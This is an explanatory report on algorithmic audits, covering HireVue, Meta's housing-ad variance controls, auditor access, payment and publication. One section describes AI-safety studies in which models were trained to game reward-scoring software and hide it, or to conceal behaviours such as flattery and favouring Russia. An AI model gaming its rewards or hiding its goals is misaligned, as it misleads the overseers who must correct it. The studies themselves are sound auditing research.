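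None of these audits measured how the software treats disabled people, although ORCAA had noticed the gap in 2020. Employers often don't collect disability data, so HireVue considered disability only when a customer had the data. HireVue was also still studying whether accents affected scores, and ORCAA recorded concern that candidates with speech disorders might be at a disadvantage.

On 19 March 2025, the ACLU, Public Justice and others filed a complaint against HireVue and the software company Intuit with Colorado's civil-rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (Public Justice, 2025). They filed it on behalf of D.K., a Deaf and Pawnee woman who speaks with a deaf accent. She had worked for Intuit for several tax seasons, received bonuses every year and, with her manager's encouragement, applied for promotion in 2024.

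ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) alleges that Intuit required D.K. to take a HireVue interview even though she had already warned a colleague that the system could exclude disabled applicants. She asked for a person to caption the spoken questions, and Intuit allegedly failed to provide one. After rejecting her, Intuit sent her feedback advising her to "practice active listening". The complaint also cites a study in which speech-recognition systems got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers.

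These are allegations, and the one about automated scoring is weaker than the one about captions. The complaint describes what HireVue's software can do and how it would probably treat a deaf accent, but it gives no transcript or score from D.K.'s interview to support these claims. The refusal of captions is easier to check, because there should be emails. The two agencies do not appear to have published a decision.

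Even if the complaint fails, it raises an issue that New York's audits don't cover, because they examine only race and sex. The ORCAA audit did record the concern, and proposed that candidates contact the employer's diversity team about alternatives before starting. That remedy depends on the employer, and the complaint alleges that Intuit's invitation gave no information about accommodations.

| Date | Who examined or challenged HireVue | Main concern | Gap |
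|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | EPIC | Secrecy and facial recognition | Didn't settle how groups fared |
| 2020 | ORCAA | Fairness of one assessment in one use | Custom products, most data on disability |
| 2021 | Landers Workforce Science | Quality of the occupational psychology | A commissioned audit of method |
| 2023 | DCI Consulting | Race and gender ratios | Disability and age |
| 2025 | ACLU and others | One Deaf applicant's interview | How often the same thing happens |

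### How journalists and academics tested Facebook's advertisements

Successive audits of HireVue addressed different questions. But outsiders' findings about Facebook's housing advertisements led to a legal requirement, and the company then built a control to meet it.

In 2016 ProPublica reported that advertisers could use Facebook to discriminate, and Facebook quickly promised a system to catch such advertisements. The promised system addressed advertisers who deliberately excluded people. But Facebook's own algorithm also selects which members of an advertiser's chosen audience see each advertisement, and it can favour one group even if the advertiser has excluded nobody.

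In 2019, researchers led by Ali and Sapiezynski developed a test that isolates the algorithm's part by comparing paired advertisements. Imana, Shen and colleagues, who later adapted the method, describe it in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025). Researchers give two advertisements the same neutral targeting and compare who sees them. If one reaches mostly men and the other mostly women, the advertiser's targeting can't be the reason.

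Facebook doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an advertisement. Researchers infer it from location by building an audience with, for instance, only Black voters from some areas and only white voters from others. In the 2019 experiments, delivery was skewed by both gender and race.

Also in 2019, Facebook settled a case with the National Fair Housing Alliance. Outside researchers then tested two of its tools for finding new audiences, including Special Ad Audiences, which finds people who resemble an advertiser's existing audience. They found that demographic bias persisted despite the settlement's measures. A company can remove a forbidden option from its menus without changing the outcome much, so someone has to test the outcome.

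### From public finding to legal target

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development investigated Facebook, charged it with discrimination and referred the case to the Justice Department. The Justice Department sued the parent company, by then called Meta, on 21 June 2022, and a court approved a settlement six days later. According to the Justice Department's case page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta had to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing and build a new system to even out who saw housing advertisements. It also paid a penalty of $115,054, then the maximum under the Fair Housing Act.

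Meta and the Justice Department still had to turn "discriminatory delivery" into something they could measure. They settled on a figure called variance. For each group, let *e* be its share of the eligible audience, weighted by how many advertisements of any kind its members saw in the past 30 days. Let *d* be its share of the times the housing advertisement appeared on someone's screen. Then:

variance = ½ × the sum of |*e* − *d*| over all groups

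If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, but 40% of an advertisement's appearances are to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. Meta would have to move a tenth of all appearances from women to men to match the eligible audience.

In January 2023 the two sides agreed how many housing advertisements had to stay within each limit:

| Variance no higher than | Advertisements appearing at least 300 times | Advertisements appearing at least 1,000 times |
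|---|---|---|
| 10%, by sex | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| 5%, by sex | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| 10%, by estimated race | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| 5%, by estimated race | 56.8% | 61.0% |

The Justice Department had alleged discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin, but the eight targets cover only sex and estimated race or ethnicity. A system that kept housing advertisements from families with children could still meet all of them.

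### How Meta's control worked

Meta built the Variance Reduction System to meet the targets. Meta chooses which advertisement to show someone through an automatic auction. The system repeatedly measures who has seen a housing advertisement, then raises or lowers the advertisement's bids to bring its actual audience closer to its eligible audience. The part that adjusts the bids doesn't receive each person's sex or race. Meta separately uses surnames and postcodes to estimate race when it measures the overall result.

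An outside reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, checked Meta's compliance every four months. Guidehouse discloses in one of its reports that Meta proposed it for the role with the Justice Department's consent. Meta paid for the reviews. In the first reporting period, Guidehouse recalculated the variance of every housing advertisement covered by the review. Guidehouse confirmed that Meta had met the standards, according to Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023).

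The review tested Meta's arithmetic more than it tested Facebook itself. Imana and colleagues explain that Guidehouse received totals for each advertisement, recalculated the results and compared them with the targets. It ran no test advertisements and had little way to check whether Meta's counts were right. The Justice Department had announced that Meta must provide any information necessary to verify compliance, with the court to settle disputes, so the reviewer had more formal power to check Meta's data than its routine work reflected.

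### What outsiders found when they tested the control

In the first independent test of the system, Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements, one with the control and one without. They switched the control on by labelling an advertisement for something else, such as golf or a hair product, as a housing advertisement. They spent $20 on each advertisement and used audiences balanced by race and sex.

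The control reduced variance by race from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs where it was measured, and to below 5% in 15 of them. Even without the control, variance by gender was below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs.

The test is good evidence that the system strongly pulls very different advertisements towards a similar audience, but it can't independently confirm that this is the audience the settlement calls for. The researchers couldn't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them from the average results of the advertisements that had the control. Those advertisements would naturally fall close to their own average, even if that average differed from the eligible audience.

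The researchers also found that the control raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. Meta could therefore meet its legal target while advertisers paid the cost and fewer users learned about a flat or a mortgage. The researchers tested another way of dividing an advertisement's budget, which reached more people from every group at a lower cost than Meta's system, so this loss was avoidable.

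The settlement's measure allows such a result because it doesn't require anyone to see more advertisements. Suppose an audience is half white and half Black, and an advertisement reaches 650 white people and 350 Black people once each. The variance is 15%. If Meta cuts the number of white viewers to 350, the variance falls to zero, although no additional Black person has seen the advertisement.

Counting appearances instead of people creates another gap. If the eligible audience is evenly split between men and women, an advertisement that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. The targets also count every advertisement equally, however many people it reaches, and let Meta exceed the 10% limit for race on 19% of larger advertisements. In a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all appearances. No evidence shows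 that Meta exempted its biggest advertisers, but the reviewer's published checks would not have ruled it out. Imana and colleagues recommend separate targets for small and large advertisements.

Meta also chose to use the system for job and credit advertisements, which the settlement didn't cover. Here the researchers tested only the hair-product advertisement, three times under each label:

| How the researchers labelled the advertisement | Share of appearances to Black users |
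|---|---|
| Housing, with binding targets | 43–44% |
| Jobs or credit, with no binding targets | 55–60% |
| None of these, so no control | 60–65% |

One advertisement is too few to establish how Meta treats job and credit advertisements in general, but the same control worked much better where a court could enforce the result. An auditor who checked only whether Meta had the control would have missed this difference.

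Court oversight was due to run until 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced whether the system or the outside reviews continued after that date. The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta but contains no variance targets, so the 81% and 91.7% targets bind the company only if they have been extended. Researchers can still repeat the paired tests, because any advertiser can run them.

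### Which audits led to change

Birhane and colleagues looked for documented effects of audits by different kinds of auditor, including changes to products, fines and new laws. They judged that journalists' audits had the greatest impact. Investigations by the news organisations ProPublica and The Markup preceded changes at Facebook, Amazon and Google, and the abolition of an algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients for liver transplants. The researchers credit such journalism with inspiring the housing settlement, though government investigators and academics also contributed.

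Civil-society groups often got results through the courts. The law firm Foxglove, for example, helped overturn an algorithm that graded British school-leavers and halt another that sorted visa applications. Regulators could impose penalties directly, as the ICO did when it fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. The effects of academic audits were often unclear when the audits were published, and those of consultancies' audits were mostly unknown.

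Birhane and colleagues nevertheless concluded that neither the type of auditor nor the timing was the main reason some audits worked. Audits had more effect when they named a particular product and made specific demands, and when the auditors worked with the people affected and publicised the results. Critics said ORCAA's audit of HireVue was too general to support any specific demand. *Gender Shades* was an academic study that named three companies, and their products improved.

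This advice is plausible, but the comparison behind it is uneven. The researchers compared 341 academic studies from computing conferences between 2018 and 2022, most of which few people outside the field will have heard of, with the work of two of the most prominent news outlets and six prominent civil-society organisations. Well-known auditors are often well known because their work changed something, so a fair comparison would include newspaper investigations that nobody acted on.

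Confidentiality also makes the audits' effects hard to compare. If an in-house auditor persuades a bank to abandon a biased loan model before launch, the public may never hear about it, whereas a newspaper will report the effects of its own investigation. Consultancies' audits may therefore achieve more than the public record suggests. They may also achieve less, because some companies avoid commissioning an audit they expect to go badly. ORCAA's founder, Cathy O'Neil, told The Markup that she most often lost work because lawyers feared learning of a problem their company couldn't fix.

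It is also hard to know what would have happened without an audit. Anyone who knew only the date of the press release would think HireVue phased out facial analysis because of ORCAA's work. The re-test of *Gender Shades* is stronger evidence than most because it included two other companies for comparison.

Birhane and colleagues deliberately counted many kinds of impact, including media coverage, so their count can't show whether anyone is better off. HireVue's removal of facial analysis qualifies as a change, but it didn't help candidates whose speech the software couldn't understand. Meta's new system also qualifies, although advertisers in the paired tests reached fewer people for their money.

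## Disputes over access, payment and publication

Companies and auditors often disagree about how much an auditor should see, who should choose and pay the auditor, and who should read the report. Guidehouse could recalculate the figures Meta gave it, but it ran no test advertisements. The academics who ran such tests had no access to Meta's figures.

### What black-box tests miss

Companies that restrict access usually cite trade secrets, privacy and security. Source code can help a competitor, and job applicants' records contain details they never agreed to share. For the most capable models, the main worry is theft, because someone who copied the weights could run the model without its safeguards. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists lower risk as an advantage of black-box access. Google went further in 2021 while lobbying the EU on its AI Act, saying there would always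 be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

Casper and colleagues call Google's claim unsubstantiated. Their main argument is that an auditor can prove a system can give harmful answers by getting one, but getting none shows only that those particular questions didn't produce one.

Auditors with access to a model's weights can search for failures more systematically. They can calculate which small changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely, instead of guessing. They can also train the model on a few harmful examples to see whether its safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. And they can test the model without its filters, whereas a black-box auditor often can't tell whether the model refused a request or a filter blocked it.

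Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to please conservative or liberal users. A black-box auditor can only check the answers for pandering. An auditor with white-box access can also look for signs of the user's politics in the model's internal activity. If there are none, the model has no basis for treating the two groups differently. Failing to find such signs is stronger evidence against pandering than a set of harmless answers, although the auditor's method may have been too weak to detect them.

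### Two experiments on access

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how the company tested auditors' methods on a model with a known fault. Researchers trained the model to exploit supposed errors in the software that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to unsuitable recipes because it had learned that the software gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the weights and a sample of the training data, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, and found the hidden objective. The fourth team had no training data and failed to find it.

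The result supports Casper and colleagues, though it is stronger evidence for access to training data than for access to weights. The fastest team used a tool that reads the model's internal activity, and one researcher found the key documents in 90 minutes. But Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text about misbehaving AI worked equally well. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and real training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains the fault.

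A larger experiment, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), favoured black-box methods. It used 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and each trained not to admit to it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each attempt.

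With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best black-box tool, which was also the best tool overall, raised this to 58%. It used a second model to write many different openings, which the audited model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, but on models trained more strongly not to confess, they did slightly worse on average than chat alone.

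These results weaken but don't refute the case for white-box access. An auditor with white-box access can still use every black-box method, and the agent often used its tools badly. The best tool also required more access than most public chatbots offer, because it had the model continue raw text. The experiment didn't test access to training data or company documents. In the hardest group of models, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, so an audit that found nothing would be weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour, whatever the auditor's access.

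The access an auditor needs depends on what the auditor wants to claim. An auditor can use paired applications to show that a hiring tool treats women differently, without seeing the code. To claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, an auditor needs the developer's records and probably the weights, and should still be cautious.

### Access without a leak

Companies can let auditors examine a system without giving them a copy. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface through which auditors run their own analyses on the company's servers. The company could also give auditors mock versions of the model and data to develop tests on, then run those tests on the real ones. Auditors who need unrestricted access can work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts can penalise leaks. *Outsider Oversight* points out that NIST already tests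 facial recognition through an interface that protects the companies' models.

Casper and colleagues argue that, with such precautions, auditors need be no more likely to leak secrets than employees, whom rival AI companies regularly try to hire. This answers most of the objection about trade secrets. The security objection is stronger for the most capable models, because every additional person with access gives thieves another target. This justifies limiting how many auditors can see the weights, but not excluding all of them.

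Controlled access also lets the company know when the auditor is looking. *Outsider Oversight* cites a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients reported cleaner conditions during inspection periods. An auditor should therefore choose which logs and dates to examine, and sometimes give no notice.

### Legal threats and account bans

Outside auditors have no contract to protect them. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to researchers at New York University who were using data from volunteers to study its advertisements, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts. AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, faced legal threats over its research on Instagram, and Clearview AI subpoenaed civil-society groups. Researchers in the United States worry that companies will use an anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, against auditors who scrape data.

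Facebook had reason to be careful with its users' data, because the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of them through an academic's quiz app. But the volunteers in New York had chosen to share the advertisements they saw. If a company can ban researchers on privacy grounds, it can also use privacy as an excuse to stop criticism.

*Outsider Oversight*, by Raji and her co-authors, proposes accrediting auditors and limiting when a company can hold them liable. Auditors could lose their accreditation if they sold a company's information to a competitor, used its data for another purpose or neglected security. An oversight board could vet auditors and arrange access. Accreditation would be open to journalists, law firms and public-interest groups as well as academics.

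Under this plan, whoever grants accreditation could refuse it to a troublesome newspaper. It would be safer to require accreditation only for access to confidential material, and to protect anyone who tests a public product in good faith. Companies could also promise not to sue or ban people who follow published testing rules, as many already do for those who report security flaws. A law would protect researchers better, because a company can withdraw its promise.

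### Platform data under Article 40

The EU has given researchers a legal right to data from very large platforms and search engines. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains the two routes under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. Researchers who want publicly accessible data, such as posts, apply directly to the platform. For other data, they need a national regulator to vet them and request the data on their behalf. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they need the data to study systemic risks, keep it secure, and publish their results free of charge.

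Auditors could use non-public data to answer questions that they can't answer with outside tests. For example, platforms constantly try out new features on some of their users, and the results might show whether a company knew that a change spread harmful posts.

As of 16 September 2026, nearly 11 months after the detailed rules took effect, regulators had not approved any requests for non-public data. This finding comes from a conference talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German research institute, summarised in Bruns (2026), *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Regulators question applicants over several rounds, and researchers must apply separately for each platform. Applicants must also guess what data a platform holds, because the catalogues that platforms must publish are superficial.

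Platforms objected that their data was sensitive and that researchers might handle it carelessly. Weller replied that they regularly sell data to paying customers. Another problem, according to *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026), is that the Act never defines "data". Platforms interpret the term narrowly, as predefined sets of anonymous totals. Researchers who received only totals would, like Guidehouse, be unable to check the counts behind them.

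The European Commission has enforced researchers' right to public data. It fined X in December 2025 partly for obstructing their access, and two months earlier it issued preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over the same duty to provide access. But these cases are a small part of its enforcement. Scott (2026), in *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*, puts total fines under the Act at €870 million, 86% of it from AliExpress and Temu. No platform appears to have paid a fine for withholding non-public data, which is unsurprising because regulators had approved no requests for it. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that case law has not clarified whether individuals can go to court over breaches of the Act, so a researcher may have to wait for a regulator to intervene.

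Most journalists and campaigners can't use the vetted route, because they don't belong to a research organisation. *Outsider Oversight* warned in 2022 that giving access only to academics would favour questions of academic interest over those that matter to other communities. On 4 December 2026 the Commission opened a six-week consultation on the Act, including the role of outside groups in enforcement.

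### When the auditee chooses and pays

Companies have a reasonable case for choosing and paying their own auditors. The business that profits from a system then pays to have it checked, and can hire someone who understands the technology. Few cities could afford to audit every employer's hiring software.

An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client, and X hired a different firm after a critical audit. *Outsider Oversight* collects evidence from other industries. Car owners who can choose their inspector prefer a lenient one. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. Financial auditors did worse work for clients who were willing to buy other services from them. Making companies change auditors regularly is only a partial remedy, because a new auditor takes time to learn how the company works. Studies of compulsory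 rotation have had mixed results.

The best evidence for changing how auditors are chosen and paid comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a two-year field experiment with industrial plants that were required to have their pollution audited. Some plants continued to choose and pay their auditors as usual, and those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher.

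The researchers randomly chose a group of other plants, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a common pool and had other people repeat some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, they also rewarded auditors for accuracy. These auditors reported more truthfully and wrongly passed far fewer plants, and the plants reduced their emissions.

*Outsider Oversight* treats this as evidence about who pays. But the experiment changed selection, payment and checking together, so it can't show how much each contributed. They probably also reinforce one another. Suppose an honest report would cost the auditor a client worth *C*. A regulator rechecks a share *q* of audits, a recheck exposes a false report with probability *d*, and an auditor caught this way loses *F*. Honesty is then the more profitable choice only if:

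*q* × *d* × *F* > *C*

Suppose a client is worth $200,000 to an auditor, the regulator rechecks one audit in ten, and a recheck always exposes a false report. The penalty must then exceed $2 million to deter the auditor from filing one. If the auditor's income doesn't depend on pleasing the client, the auditor has almost nothing to gain from a false report, so a much smaller penalty is enough.

This should carry over well to New York's hiring audits, because a second auditor can recalculate an impact ratio from the same records, just as a second inspector can measure the same chimney. It carries over less well to frontier models, since specialists often disagree about whether a safety test was adequate. If rechecks caught only a quarter of bad audits, the penalty in this example would have to exceed $8 million. Random assignment also works best with many interchangeable auditors, but few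 people are qualified to audit these models.

Accurate reports also need an enforceable standard behind them. Gujarat's plants had to meet a legal limit, and a regulator could punish them for exceeding it. New York's law sets no minimum impact ratio, so a more accurate audit would inform applicants but wouldn't require the employer to change anything.

*Outsider Oversight* recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose auditors, or that a central fund pay them. Its proposed oversight board could also discipline auditors and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit. California's new register of auditors will serve some of these functions, but companies will still choose and pay their auditors.

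### When a public body should do the audit

Some audits may be too important to leave to private firms, even if they are paid from a common pool. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares who develops each audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it in nine auditing systems, mostly American, in industries such as aviation, finance, telecommunications and medical software.

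Public bodies did more of the auditing where failures could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, companies' claims were expensive to verify, or the information was sensitive. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved at every stage. For radio equipment, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies check the auditors.

Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should carry out safety-critical tests of advanced AI models, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public supervision could do black-box tests and check companies' security and governance. The United States or the EU might need hundreds of public staff for this, funded by both taxes and industry fees.

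The nine cases show how governments divide the work, but Stein and colleagues did not measure whether the division is effective. Public bodies make mistakes too, as New York City's consumer department did when it reviewed hiring audits. Still, a public body has no client to lose and often has experience handling secrets, so it is a sensible choice for the few audits that need the most sensitive access.

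### Confidentiality and publication

Employees may speak more freely if their words won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Some companies therefore ask their lawyers to commission an audit, hoping that legal privilege will keep it out of court. Privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients about legal advice, but generally not the underlying facts. Fear of disclosure seems to prevent some audits, as the founder of the auditing firm ORCAA found.

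Outsiders can't correct mistakes in an audit they never see. *Outsider Oversight* cites an analysis of monitoring by the accountancy firm PwC. PwC had missed major violations, partly because managers screened the information and interviews in advance. Confidentiality kept other researchers and campaigners from checking PwC's work.

Other industries have found compromises between publication and confidentiality. The body that oversees American financial auditors keeps its criticism of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes a summary of its safety review of a medical device, without confidential details, after making its decision. For AI, *Outsider Oversight* proposes a register of all audits, with summaries available to the public or to people who pass a vetting process.

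Delaying publication of an audit makes sense when a company can fix a fault before it hurts anyone. The delay is harder to justify after people have been harmed, because an applicant whom a biased tool rejected last year gains nothing from an unannounced fix. People should at least be able to learn from the public version of the report whether the fault could have affected them.

Reports are more useful when people can compare them. Scott and Jahangir describe a free online library of the audits and risk assessments published under the Digital Services Act. Users can connect an AI assistant to it, search across companies and years, and get page references to the originals.

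### Audit washing

A company can publish an audit and still mislead people about what it covered. It might choose its safest product for the audit, as critics suspected HireVue of doing, or help the auditors frame their questions, as Pymetrics did. It might also give the auditor too little access to find problems, then advertise that the audit found none.

Casper and colleagues argue that such an audit can be worse than none, because it leads the public and regulators to trust a system without good reason and discourages further checks. They don't measure how often this happens, but the risk is plausible because people can mistake a narrow certificate for a general guarantee.

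The best protection is to publish the audit's scope, who chose it, who paid, what access the auditor had and which tests they ran. The contract should also let the auditor publicly correct the company if it misrepresents the findings. Otherwise, a non-disclosure agreement could stop the person who best understands the report from objecting to a misleading press release.

### Audits as legal protection

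Audit washing becomes more dangerous if passing an audit also protects a company in court. Someone harmed by an audited system could lose their case because the auditor missed the fault, and companies would have more reason to look for a lenient auditor. California dropped an early proposal to give developers a legal defence if an auditor had certified the model.

Supporters of legal protection reply that without it, companies have a reason not to look for faults. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that an employer's hiring tool is unlawfully biased, and a successful claim would cost $2 million. If the employer never checks, rejected applicants have perhaps a 5% chance of discovering any bias and winning, so the expected cost is 0.2 × 0.05 × $2 million, or $20,000. If an audit would give applicants the evidence and raise that chance to 50%, the expected cost becomes $200,000, so an employer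 that considers only lawsuits over past decisions will not commission the audit.

The law can encourage companies to look for faults without rewarding them for passing an audit. A court could refuse to admit an employer's voluntary audit report as evidence if the employer had promptly fixed the fault and told the regulator. Job applicants could still sue using the employer's ordinary records. Pilots in the United States have similar protection. They can avoid a penalty by reporting their own unintentional mistakes, unless they committed a crime or caused an accident.

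Under this compromise, applicants who never learn about the bias will not sue, so some of them will lose compensation that a public report might have brought them. The regulator should therefore be able to order the company to notify them. The argument for protection is much weaker where the law already requires an audit, because the company has to look for bias anyway.

### A division of work

No single arrangement suits every audit, but the following one would deal with many of these objections:

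| Work | Who supplies the criterion | Access | Who pays | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Lawmakers and regulators | Records, staff, data and tests of the system | The industry, through a common pool | The regulator in full, the public with secrets removed |
| Safety tests of frontier models | A public body, advised by specialists | Weights, training data and internal test results, on a secure site | Taxpayers and developers | The government and developer in full, the public in summary |
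| Risk-management audit | The company's directors, who should count harm to outsiders | Everything relevant inside the company | The company | Directors, and the regulator if it investigates |
| Civil-society audit | The auditors, after consulting the people affected | The public product, and platform data after vetting | Donors, universities and news organisations | Everyone, with personal data removed |

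A company should be free to pay for an audit that only its directors will use, because a lenient auditor would mainly mislead the company itself. If the company uses the result to reassure the public or satisfy a regulator, other people are relying on the auditor's independence, and the case for paying auditors from a common pool is much stronger.

Regulators also need to decide which companies to audit most closely. *Outsider Oversight* recommends a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, and notes that complaints about American nursing homes predicted the homes' results at later inspections. But people in low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems such as bad roads. Regulators should therefore follow up complaints and civil-society auditors' findings, and also audit some companies chosen at random.
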